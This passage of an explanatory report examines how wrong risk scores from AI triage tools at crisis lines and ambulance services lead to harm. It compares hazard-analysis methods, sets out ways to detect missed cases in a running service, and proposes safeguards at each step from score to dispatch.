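The loss scenarios explain why any of these things would happen, which the table doesn't do. They often depend on what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, meaning a person's beliefs about the situation or the information a program has stored about it. A complete scenario explains where any error in that model came from.

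### A scenario that ends in delay

On a busy Friday night, a woman texts, "Sorry to bother you, can't sleep again." The model doesn't flag her. Ten minutes later she adds that her pills are next to her, but the model scores only opening messages, so her place in the queue stays the same.

A counsellor answers after 28 minutes, the average unflagged wait in the one-counsellor example. He wrongly assumes the software has read everything she wrote. Because there is no flag, he skims her messages, misses the one about the pills and begins by asking about her sleep. He doesn't ask about suicide until twelve minutes later, and by then she has taken the pills.

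The counsellor sends an emergency request. The supervisor is busy with another texter and opens it 13 minutes later. The form still has the label "low acuity", so she asks the counsellor whether he is sure, which takes another 4 minutes. The emergency centre then takes 8 minutes to locate the phone and send an ambulance, which sets off 65 minutes after the first text.

The model's mistake started the delay, which lasted longer because the software's estimate of her risk was based on old information, the counsellor misunderstood what a missing flag meant, and the label led the supervisor to doubt a correct request. A more accurate score for the opening message might not have helped, because that message contained no sign of danger.

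### An armed response in which every part works as specified

A 17-year-old boy texts the line and writes, "I keep thinking about my dad's old gun." What follows obeys every rule the service and the emergency centre have written:

| Link | Rule | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Add the label "weapon mentioned" to any conversation that mentions a weapon. | The boy's conversation gets the label and moves up the queue. |
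| Front-line decision | Ask about suicidal thoughts and access to means, and record the answers. | He says he has thought about suicide but his father sold the gun years ago. The counsellor records both answers in her notes. |
| Request | Ask for help if a texter with suicidal thoughts doesn't reply for 15 minutes. The form automatically includes all labels. | His phone battery dies. The form contains the label but not the notes. |
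| Authorisation | Approve if there are suicidal thoughts and nobody can reach the texter. | The supervisor approves the request and reports the label to the emergency centre. |
| Dispatch | Send armed police first if the report mentions a weapon. | Officers set off to a "suicidal male, possible gun". |
| Correction | Enter any update in the incident record. | The boy charges his phone and texts that he is safe. The dispatcher updates the record, but the officers have already left their car and can't see the screen. |

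The officers meet him at the front door with their guns drawn.

The label described the message accurately, because the boy had mentioned a weapon. It became dangerous when the emergency centre took it to mean that there might be a weapon in the house. The later correction went to a screen that nobody was watching. Similarly, the cancellation at Kenwood did not reach the officers on their way to the school.

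Testing the parts separately would not reveal this pathway, because the model, the form and all the staff would pass. Different organisations also set the rules. The supplier might define the label, the crisis line might design the form, and the city might decide when to send armed police, so nobody is responsible for how the three rules work together.

### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

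What people do on a busy night also differs from the written rules. Erik Hollnagel created the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004 to study everyday work, including the adjustments that usually make it go well. Analysts draw each activity as a hexagon whose corners stand for its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and controls. They connect the hexagons and look for places where normal variation in one activity could disturb another.

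An analyst using FRAM might begin by asking staff at the crisis line how Friday nights differ from quiet mornings. Counsellors might say that they write shorter notes when the queue is long. Supervisors might read only the form, trusting that the counsellor has put anything important in it, while dispatchers might ask fewer questions because they trust the supervisors. Each shortcut saves time and usually does no harm. When they coincide, nobody outside the first conversation learns that the boy's father sold the gun. The FRAM term for this combined effect is resonance.

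FRAM doesn't produce a probability or a ranking, so it can't easily show which combination to deal with first. It also depends on staff describing their shortcuts honestly, which they may not do if they expect managers to punish them.

### What each method finds at the crisis line

| Question or pathway | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA | FRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model misses a texter in danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
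| The model and the counsellor both miss the danger | As two separate failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A true label leads to an armed response | Probably not | Only if the analyst already suspects it | Yes | Possibly |
| Staff take more shortcuts when the queue is long | Possibly | Only if the analyst already suspects it | Possibly | Yes |
| How likely is the outcome? | Rough ranking | Numerical estimate | No | No |

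These entries describe what each method leads analysts to look for, and an experienced analyst could find any of the pathways with any of the methods. A team using FMEA could add "label remains after the danger has passed" to its table, but it would have to think of this while looking for failures, and no part of the service failed. A team using STPA is more likely to find this pathway because it has to consider whether each lasting action could continue too long.

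FMEA covers ordinary breakdowns, including unreliable parts that are a nuisance but not a danger. Slides published by INCOSE, a systems engineering organisation, assign that category to FMEA and not to STPA. Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate how much a safeguard would help. If a crisis line could do only one analysis of a new triage model, STPA would probably be the best choice, because most of the cases in earlier sections involved missing or outdated information rather than broken equipment. The crisis line could then use a small fault tree to compare the most serious pathways.

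### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that, in every comparison, STPA identified all the causes that older methods found and many more. They say that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA identified its cause. They also claim that STPA takes much less time and money. But they helped to develop the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons.

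Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, split into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The students wrote down the software safety requirements they identified.

| Method | Share of requirements ("recall") | Share of requirement types | Average time |
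| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute of work. It was also the slowest method, contrary to the handbook's claim, although the students were beginners. The groups using STPA took almost all of their two-hour sessions. The researchers report statistically significant differences in both effectiveness and time.

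The recall figures are weaker evidence than they look. They probably show each method's share of everything the groups wrote down, not the proportion of real problems it caught. The figures add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no requirement turned up under two methods or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Groups analysing the same system are likely to find some of the same requirements, so separate counting is the more likely explanation. There were also only nine group analyses, three for each method.

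Comparisons by professionals are also hard to interpret because the methods count different things. In a 2016 study listed by Hindmarsh and colleagues, Pawlicki and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios. A single failure mode can have several causes, so the 472 scenarios don't prove that STPA found more dangers. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes.

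Neither count shows whether patients or passengers were safer afterwards. A pilot of STPA at Google provides slightly more relevant evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a Google service and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was a judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that a small team can find serious defects.

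A busy service may not have time for even a modest analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics over six months and completed 8 analyses. Lack of time stopped 7 of the others.

### Studies of machine learning and emergency response

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, one of several adaptations of STPA for machine learning. DeepSTPA also covers how the model is developed and the separate functions inside it. In the paper's own comparison, it identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. For the crisis line, DeepSTPA could include a developer's decision to train the model on past referrals, which the control table above leaves out.

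*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with machine-learning components. It treats faulty information from the software as a hazard, and the software could be required either to avoid giving such information or to warn the user about it. This suits triage well, since no service can require its model never to be wrong. The paper calls STPA labour-intensive and proposes using large language models to help with it.

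*E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to AI ethics and adds loss of fairness to the losses it considers. A crisis line could likewise count it as a loss when some groups of texters wait longer than others with the same level of need. The team would then have to look for information about waits by group. Seattle's nurse line would have failed at that step because nobody tracked the waits.

The scenario step has depended heavily on the analyst's skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can check for gaps.

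Researchers have extended STPA to other kinds of AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error rather than follow written rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. One of the paper's requirements is that safeguards match the abilities of the model in use and that the system detect any mismatch. This would also help a crisis line when its supplier replaces the model, because a threshold chosen for the old version may not suit the new one.

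Of these studies, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) may be the closest to triage in structure. It discusses STPA for software that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and gives the prediction to human operators. As on a crisis line, a wrong prediction does harm mainly through how people act on it.

Recent radiotherapy studies are also useful models. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* lists delayed treatment as a hazard in its own right. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* covers equipment from several suppliers. Emergency services face the same situation when a label passes from one company's software to another's.

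There is much less work on emergency response itself. A PubMed search finds no hazard analysis of a dispatch centre, although engineering journals or unpublished reports may contain some. One related project, *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) Modelling*, examined crash calls at Park House, a mental health hospital in Manchester. These calls summon a resuscitation team from the neighbouring general hospital. Earlier calls had problems with ward access, equipment and the mental health staff's inexperience with such emergencies. The plan was to map the response, change it and map it again. The coordination problems between the two hospitals are much like those between a crisis line and an emergency centre, but no AI was involved.

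### When errors feed back into the system

The fault tree above runs in one direction, from a wrong score to a bad outcome, but some errors also feed back into their causes. For example, long waits can lead to repeat calls that make the waits even longer. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) used 1,000 computer-generated patient records to simulate this kind of effect in a clinic with five AI tools, for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. The paper is an April 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

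The preprint uses an amplification factor to measure how the tools' errors combine. A factor of 1 means the errors simply add up, while a higher factor means they make one another worse.

| Simulated tools | Amplification factor (range) |
| --- | --- |
| Documentation and coding only | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) |
| All five, without a feedback loop | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) |
| All five, with referrals affecting later scheduling | 2.25 (2.03 to 2.49) |

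When the simulation linked only two tools, some of their errors cancelled out. When it linked all five, the errors roughly added up. Adding a loop from referrals back to scheduling more than doubled the errors' effect. The preprint concludes that regulators should focus on such loops and not only on the individual tools.

The result illustrates how a loop can matter more than the number of tools, but it doesn't show that real clinics behave this way. Some of the error rates came from published studies, but the researchers built the loop themselves, and its effect depends on the strength they chose. The narrow ranges measure only variation between 100 runs of the same simulation, not uncertainty about its assumptions.

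Loops also matter when a team acts on a hazard analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that most of the recommended fixes in radiotherapy added to the department's work, often through extra checks or procedures. Very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error. On a crisis line, extra work lengthens the queue. With 8 contacts an hour and one counsellor, a new check that lengthens the average contact from 6 minutes to 7 would raise the average wait without triage from 24 minutes to 98. A team that adds a safeguard therefore needs to repeat the analysis with the safeguard included.

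## How to detect wrong scores in a running service

Hazard analysis can show how a wrong score might do harm, but the number of wrong scores has to be measured while the service is running. The service's ordinary records can give a misleading count because the scores influence what goes into them.

### The selective labels problem

When a case gets a low score, often nobody checks what happened next, as with the untracked ambulance waits in Seattle. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its true outcome. The "label" here is that outcome, not the risk label on a screen. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits the formal definition to two papers from 2017. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant misses a hearing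 only if it releases them.

The problem makes a model look better than it is. In the invented service with 1,000 contacts, the model flags 80 of the 100 urgent ones. Suppose staff follow up all 170 flagged contacts but only 83 of the 830 unflagged ones, chosen at random, and so find 2 of the 20 missed cases:

| | In reality | In the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent contacts | 100 | 82 |
| Urgent contacts that the model flagged | 80 | 80 |
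| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |

A better model can look worse than the old one if nobody follows up unflagged contacts. Suppose the old model flagged 80 of 100 urgent cases, and a new model flags 90, including 15 that the old one missed. The records contain only the first 80 urgent cases, so the old model's sensitivity appears to be 100%. The new model flags 75 of those 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%, and the 15 extra cases it finds are counted as false alarms.

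In the first example, the service could correct the error by multiplying the 2 missed cases by 10 to get 20, because it chose the 83 contacts at random. Usually, though, staff follow up the people who worry them. If they found 12 missed cases that way, multiplying by 10 would give 120, six times too many. When decision-makers know things that are not in the records, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for a model's performance.

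Statistical corrections also fail for groups that staff never follow up, since there are no outcomes to extrapolate from. One proposal is to treat experts' judgement as the right answer wherever they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this method in simulations of a child-protection hotline, where it usually did better than the alternatives. But if experts consistently make the same mistake, the method would build it into the model.

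### Responses that change the outcome

Even complete follow-up can mislead, because it shows only what happened after the response the service chose. Suppose half of the urgent people in the invented service would be seriously harmed without quick help, and quick help prevents three-quarters of that harm. Of the 80 the model flags, 10 are harmed instead of 40. The 20 it misses get no quick help, so 10 of them are harmed.

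If the service judged flags by whether harm followed, only 10 of the 170 (6%) would look justified, although 47% were. The more harm the help prevents, the more correct flags look like false alarms. A manager might then raise the threshold and remove the priority that was protecting people.

The service can also use the same records to train its next model. Suppose counsellors trust the model when it doesn't flag someone, and so uncover only 5 of the 20 missed cases. The other 15 enter the training data as examples of people who weren't urgent, so the new model may give similar people even lower scores.

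This kind of feedback could affect Seattle's system. Beekman reported that Corti, which supplies the AI prompts, uses the city's 911 calls to train its model for the Fire Department. Their 2019 agreement described software that "trains itself by listening to actual calls". If the training data include calls that dispatchers transferred because of a prompt, the model could learn to repeat its own advice. Beekman does not report whether the data include such calls. A record of which label staff saw on each call would at least let developers check for this effect.

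### Random audits of unflagged cases

The most direct way to find missed cases is to choose unflagged contacts at random and investigate how urgent each one really was. In the invented service, 20 of the 830 unflagged contacts are urgent, or 2.4%, so an audit of 200 would find about five. The chance of finding none is about 0.976²⁰⁰, or 0.8%. (It is slightly lower if all 200 come from a single batch of 830.)

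Rarer misses require much larger audits. The third row below is the earlier example of a line with only 10 urgent contacts per 1,000, where 2 of the 893 contacts the model doesn't flag are urgent.

| Unflagged cases that are urgent | Chance that an audit of 200 finds none | Audit size for a 95% chance of finding one | Audit size for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4% | 0.8% | 123 | 189 |
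| 1% | 13% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.22% | 64% | 1,337 | 2,054 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of unflagged cases that staff must review to have a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent case is about 3 divided by the share of unflagged cases that are urgent. By the same rule, if a review of 200 unflagged cases finds no urgent ones, the true share could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, which is about 12 missed people in every 830.

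Finding missed cases is much easier than measuring how common they are. If an audit of 200 cases finds five that were missed, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. The model's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 63% to 92%. Estimating the share to within one percentage point would take about 900 cases. At 15 minutes each, that is 225 hours, compared with 50 hours for an audit of 200.

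A service can find more missed people with the same number of audits by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed people are among the 230 contacts with scores just below the threshold. Auditing 100 of those and 100 of the other 600 would find about seven missed people, compared with about five if the service chose 200 at random from all 830. The service must then scale up the count from each group separately, or it will overestimate the total.

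The auditors shouldn't see the original label, since it could influence them as it influenced the counsellors. Rereading the record isn't always enough. If nobody asked a texter about a plan, the transcript may contain no sign of danger, and only a follow-up call or a later hospital record would reveal it.

### An audit that checked only the rules

An audit can also miss an error because it uses the wrong standard. In England, call handlers without clinical training ask scripted questions, and software turns the answers into a category. Ambulances should average 7 minutes to reach Category 1 calls and 18 minutes to reach Category 2 calls, while Category 3 has a two-hour target. NHS England, which runs the health service, has approved two systems for this triage, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) and NHS Pathways. Both follow fixed rules rather than a trained model, but a wrong category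 does the same harm as a wrong score.

In August 2023 a worker at a drug and alcohol service called 999 about Aran Bradbury, 34. The worker said he was not eating or drinking, seemed catatonic, might have taken drugs and might be planning to end his life. *Aran Bradbury* (Leach, 2024), the coroner's report on his death, explains how MPDS handled the call. Reduced consciousness after taking substances would have put him in Category 2. But the code for his history of mental illness came first in the list, so the software put him in Category 3 and did not check the remaining codes.

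Paramedics arrived about two hours after the call and found the patient in critical condition. He died four days later. An auditor had checked the call and confirmed that the questions, code and category were all correct under the system's rules, so auditing more calls in the same way would not have exposed the fault.

### Linking calls to hospital and death records

Hospital and death records show what happened to people after their last contact with the service. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* used such records at three Danish emergency centres. Of 94,488 callers whom staff had rated below the highest urgency, 192 died on the day of the call. Reviewers were to judge from the medical records whether each death was preventable, because a death after a low rating doesn't prove that the rating was wrong.

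Missing data limited the audit. The centres had received 314,134 calls, but only 191,524 had both a valid personal identity number and a dispatch code. The researchers also had to exclude 40 of the 192 deaths, half because a filing system had failed in one region and the rest because of sparse notes and missing call recordings. Linking records would be even harder for a text line that has only a phone number.

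Linked records can also identify a type of call that a service tends to underrate. *The difficult medical emergency call*, another Danish study, compared calls that staff had coded as an "unclear problem" with calls coded as a specific problem. Among calls at the second-highest priority, the death rate was 26% higher when the problem was unclear (95% confidence interval 18% to 36%). The death rate did not differ at the highest priority. The study followed people for about eight months on average, so many of the deaths may have been unrelated to how quickly the ambulance arrived.

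A shorter follow-up suits urgent calls better. Researchers in England plan to link ambulance, hospital and death records for patients with suspected seizures, according to *Supporting the ambulance service to safely convey fewer patients to hospital*. They will count a case as unsafe if the patient dies or needs urgent care again within three days. Across all ambulance patients left at home, about 75% of deaths and repeat contacts occur within that period. Counting repeat contacts also helps because deaths are too rare to reveal most errors.

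### Warning signs in the service's own logs

A service can recalculate past scores from the original records and compare them with the scores that staff saw. Such a comparison revealed the zeros in Allegheny County. If the service stores every input, it can do this every night. The comparison detects broken data connections and software faults, but not a model that gives the wrong score from the right inputs.

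Override records show where staff disagree with the software. They mostly concern cases it flagged, because staff have nothing to reject when it fails to raise a flag. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, since the model may be accurate or staff may have stopped questioning it. Comparing what happened to people after staff overrode the software with what happened after they agreed with it would help to distinguish these explanations.

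Repeat calls are a better way to find missed emergencies, if someone compares what the callers say each time. *Donna Smith* (Bailey, 2024) describes a case where this did not happen. Smith, 51, had a heart attack in July 2021, and the ambulance service put her in Category 2. At 3:26 p.m., about 25 minutes after the first contact, her family called back to say that she was unconscious and breathing slowly. She was close to cardiac arrest and should have been moved to Category 1, but neither the call handler nor the computer changed the category.

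The number of calls led a clinician to phone the family at 3:37. The case moved up the list but stayed in Category 2, and the ambulance arrived at 4:06. The ambulance service later accepted that the call handler had not asked enough to establish how ill the patient was. Counting calls can't distinguish an impatient family from a dying patient. A system that compared the answers from each call could have detected that she had gone from conscious to unconscious.

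Another coroner's report, *David Briggs* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), covers five emergency calls about one man. The fourth call should have been Category 1 but stayed at Category 2. By the fifth, 48 minutes later, he was not breathing.

Cancelled alerts belong in the same log, with a record of who opened each cancellation and when. At Kenwood High School, the safety staff could have learned from such a record that the principal had seen the alert but not the cancellation. Police responses to cancelled alerts also deserve investigation even when nobody gets hurt, because someone may be hurt the next time.

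### Running a model silently

Before staff use a model, a service can run it silently on real cases, without showing staff the scores. Analysts later compare the scores with what happened. The hidden scores can't influence the records, and the test exposes gaps in the inputs that might not appear in a supplier's tidy data. The cardiac-arrest trial in Copenhagen used the same idea in a live service by randomly suppressing some of the alerts.

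A silent test takes a long time when emergencies are rare. If 1% of contacts are urgent, the service needs about 10,000 contacts to collect 100 urgent ones. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Selective labels remain a problem because staff still choose whom to follow up, so the test also needs a random audit. A silent test also can't show how staff will react to the scores.

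Corti's software ran on Seattle's calls for years before the live prompts began. According to Beekman, the company first tested whether the software could detect cardiac arrest, and the Fire Department then used it on completed calls to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. Both tasks differ from recognizing callers who can safely wait. The department's medical director said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system on more urgent calls, where a silent test would be even more important.

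### Test cases with known answers

A service can also keep a set of past or invented cases with known correct categories and run them through the software after every update. Fatal calls are particularly useful. One such call came from Kenneth Cully, 82, who called 999 in September 2025 because he could not stop his foot bleeding. The ambulance service later switched from MPDS to NHS Pathways and checked whether the new system would identify how serious such a call was. Harris (2026), in *Kenneth Cully*, reports that NHS Pathways apparently had no question about whether the bleeding was under control.

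Running the same case through two systems can expose a fault even when nobody is sure of the right answer. Theo Tuikubulau, 3, died of sepsis in July 2022 after his mother made several calls to two services. She said his lips had turned a little blue and he was fighting for every breath. In *Theo Tuikubulau*, Wiltshire (2026) found that this description led to Category 1 in MPDS but Category 2 in NHS Pathways, which did not ask about blue lips. Ambulance services can also differ. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joseph Miller*, one service downgraded a call when the patient stopped having a fit, but a neighbouring service would not have. The mast that the caller's phone connected to determined which service took the call.

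The test has to include the caller's own words. Roman Barr, 22, had a severe asthma attack in December 2023, and his lips were bluish. The call handler used the NHS Pathways wording to ask whether he was "a deathly colour". His father did not understand the question and explained that Roman had a darker skin tone. Lee (2026) concluded in *Roman Barr* that clearer wording would probably have put Roman in Category 1, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him. If a tester entered "yes" for that question, the software would pass and the test would miss the misunderstanding.

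### Coroners' reports and safety investigations

Coroners in England and Wales must by law write a report when an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths. The recipients must reply within 56 days, and most reports are public, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The reports can describe a wrong category in unusual detail. In *Miles Robinson* (Reeves, 2025), for example, the ambulance service accepted that it had put a man with chest pains in Category 3 instead of Category 2. He took an Uber to an urgent treatment centre and had a cardiac arrest when he got there.

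| Person | Problem with the category | Months from death to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donna Smith | Stayed the same after her family reported that she was worse | 30 |
| Theo Tuikubulau | Differed between two triage systems | 42 |
| Miles Robinson | Category 3 instead of Category 2 | 31 |
| Aran Bradbury | The first matching code hid a more urgent one | 14 |
| Roman Barr | His father did not understand a question | 27 |
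| Kenneth Cully | Stayed at Category 2 after he stopped responding | 7 |

These reports can't show how common wrong categories are. They cover only deaths, so they leave out survivors and nearly all over-triage. Coroners issued 654 reports on all subjects in 2025, compared with 39,100 inquest conclusions, according to *Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales*. The effect of a wrong category is also hard to separate from the effect of an ambulance shortage. Harris found that a higher category would not have saved Cully, because no ambulance was near enough.

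Some faults become visible only when someone reads several reports together. *Reports to prevent future deaths issues affecting ambulance trusts nationally*, a review by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes two men on blood-thinning medication who fell and injured their heads. Both were put in Category 3 because the software did not account for the medication, and both died. But nobody can be sure of having all the relevant reports. *Deaths in the NHS Ambulance Trusts* (2024) compared ambulance services' own lists with the official website. Three services' lists were missing reports that appeared on the website, and two other services had reports that the website did not include.

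Safety investigations within the health service can examine recordings and question staff without waiting for an inquest, but they may cover only one organisation's role. In Theo's case, the body that supports MPDS confirmed that system's Category 1 rating but could not comment on NHS Pathways. NHS England, which runs NHS Pathways, eventually confirmed the difference between the two. A fault may still go uncorrected after an investigation finds it. A review after Roman Barr's death recommended changing the "deathly colour" question, but the people responsible for the wording rejected the change.

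### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents cover more countries but contain much less detail. In 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes six filters a case must pass: someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as a cause, record it and report it, and a database must find the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database.

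An incident in which a student is handcuffed passes these filters much more easily than one in which a caller waits too long after a low score, because people may not realize that software influenced the wait. The AI Incident Database also depends heavily on a few volunteers, with 123 named contributors making 84% of its submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that almost all of the news reports the database receives are in English.

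The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards finds news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model writes each summary from three articles and that the OECD does not verify the information. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, which can inflate the count of events.

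This method may explain why the OECD entry on Seattle seems to connect the AI prompts with Pamela Hogan's case, which came before them. Beekman's article about the prompts also covered her case, and a language model could easily present the two as cause and effect.

The AI Incident Database entry on the Kenwood High School case uses three news reports, one of which wrongly says that the software called the police. An automatic classifier listed the AI as the main cause and put the case under "lack of capability or robustness". That label covers the false alert but not the cancellation that the principal missed or the phone call that sent the police, so someone searching the database for communication failures might not find the case.

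## How to close a failure pathway

Once a service knows how a wrong score leads to harm, it can add a safeguard at one or more steps in that process. Some safeguards prevent the error, some make it easier to notice, and others limit the damage.

| Link | Safeguard | Failure it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | No score when a missing input could change the label | A believable but wrong number, as in Allegheny County |
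| Queue | A maximum wait for every label, and fresh questions at every repeat call | A low rating that nobody revisits, as with Pamela Hogan |
| Front-line decision | A first judgement before the label appears | Staff who follow a wrong label or a missing flag |
| Authorisation | One named decision-maker who sees the original evidence | Approval of a summary that repeats the mistake |
| Dispatch | Wording that gives the source, confirmed cancellations, and expiry dates | Police who act on a cancelled alert, or medics kept outside by an old warning |

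Researchers have rarely tested these measures on emergency lines. Lee and colleagues found five studies of AI in dispatch decisions, covering how to prioritize requests, how to route ambulances, and when to send a drone with a defibrillator. Only one, the Swedish MADLAD trial, was randomized. Most of the evidence for safeguards therefore comes from other kinds of work, or from accidents that safeguards might have prevented.

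### Score: refuse when a missing input matters

Software can test whether an empty field could change the label by calculating the score with both the lowest and the highest plausible value. Suppose a caller doesn't know a stranger's age and the threshold is 0.50. If the score is 0.12 at age 20 and 0.19 at age 90, the label is the same and staff can use it. If the two scores are 0.41 and 0.63, the software should display "no score: age unknown" and ask the call-taker for an estimate.

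This check works only if the software can detect that the field is empty, so a failed database query must produce an error instead of a zero.

A simpler rule would withhold a score from anyone with a missing input, but it would do so too often, because about a third of the highest-priority patients in Uppsala had incomplete vital signs. A withheld score must also never count as a low score. Flagging unscored contacts keeps the least understood cases from going to the back of the queue, which is worth slightly longer waits. If this added 50 of the 1,000 contacts in the invented service to the flagged group, the flagged wait with one counsellor would rise from 5.6 to 5.8 minutes and the unflagged wait from 27.8 to 29.1.

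Showing staff how uncertain a score is may not stop them from following it. In the best available test, a trial by Spangler and colleagues, dispatchers followed the tool almost equally often whether the screen showed high or low confidence. Having the tool refuse to give a score may work better because it leaves staff no label to follow, but the two approaches still need to be compared in a trial.

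### Queue: a maximum wait and new questions

A maximum wait only changes the order of the queue, so with one counsellor and 8 contacts an hour, the average over everyone stays at 24 minutes:

0.17 × flagged wait + 0.83 × unflagged wait = 24

Cutting the average unflagged wait by one minute therefore adds 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or 4.9 minutes, to the average flagged wait. The 80 urgent people who were flagged would wait an average of 4.9 minutes longer so that the 20 who were missed could wait one minute less. This could still be worthwhile if the limit prevents a few waits of several hours, because harm may grow faster than waiting time. But the limit does more good if reaching it brings in an extra counsellor or ambulance, or at least prompts someone to check on the person.

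Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* reports that other American cities with nurse lines already do part of this. They have kept time standards for the ambulances that nurses order and designed automatic upgrades for late ones. The safeguard is therefore feasible, but this isn't evidence that patients did better. The safeguard also depends on someone measuring the waits. Tim Burgess, Seattle's deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, told Beekman that he thought it was a mistake to stop tracking them and that he hadn't known about the change.

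When someone calls again, staff should ask the same few questions as before, such as whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and then ask whether anything is new. The software can compare the two sets of answers and automatically raise the priority if any answer is worse. That comparison would have been enough in Donna Smith's case, but Pamela Hogan's would have depended on staff asking whether anything was new, because her new information was about her medical history.

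The questions take perhaps a minute per call, which matters most when repeat calls are already overloading the line. The Copenhagen trial provides no evidence about this safeguard because Blomberg and colleagues excluded repeated calls about the same incident.

### Front-line staff: judge first, then see the label

If counsellors record their own judgement before the label appears, the label can't influence their first questions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea among others in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition with advice from an AI. Designs that made people think before they accepted the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

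*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is closer to clinical work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw the AI's findings either from the start or after giving a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they found the advice less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

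A first judgement therefore weakens the influence of accurate scores as well as wrong ones. That is reasonable when a counsellor can question the texter directly, but it could have done harm in the Swedish trial, where dispatchers usually made worse choices when they rejected the tool's advice. One compromise is for the counsellor to ask further questions if the label is more urgent than their first judgement, and to keep that judgement if the label is less urgent.

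Staff also need access to the raw information, as Allegheny's workers had. For a call-taker with only a minute to decide, the screen might show the few inputs that affected the score most and mark any missing inputs.

### Authorisation: one person with the original evidence

The request for approval should go to one named supervisor and show the original conversation, recording or image first, with the front-line assessment underneath. Naming one person makes it clear who has to check. If that supervisor doesn't open the request within a few minutes, the software should pass it to a named deputy.

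The evidence for this arrangement is weak because Westbrook and colleagues' hospital study of double-checking included too few independent checks to assess them. The arrangement also takes far more of the supervisor's time than approving a summary, and that extra time can become dangerous.

### Dispatch: sources, cancellations and expiry dates

A dispatch message can briefly include its source and what has not been confirmed: "Camera software reported a possible gun at 7:04. Nobody has checked the image. Nobody at the scene has reported a weapon." Taylor's experiment supports this, because officers made good use of an accurate detail. But he did not test words such as "possible" or "unverified", and officers might ignore them, especially if nearly every message includes them.

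A cancellation should follow the same route as the alert, and each recipient should have to confirm it. Anyone who has passed the alert on must pass on the cancellation too. Suppose again that each of 15 recipients has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, and that a phone call to those who don't confirm reaches 90% of them:

| Arrangement | Chance that someone misses the cancellation | Phone calls per 1,000 cancellations |
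| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 recipients, no confirmation | 54% | 0 |
| 15 recipients, with confirmation | 7% | 750 |
| 5 recipients, with confirmation | 2.5% | 250 |

Sending the alert to fewer people reduces both the risk and the work. A service could go further and send it only to the reviewers until they have validated it. At Kenwood High School the review took no more than about two minutes, so if a gun were real, everyone else would be alerted about two minutes later at most. People could die in a shooting during that time, but the school's reviewers cancelled most alerts, and a principal who receives an unchecked alert has to wait for the review anyway or act without it.

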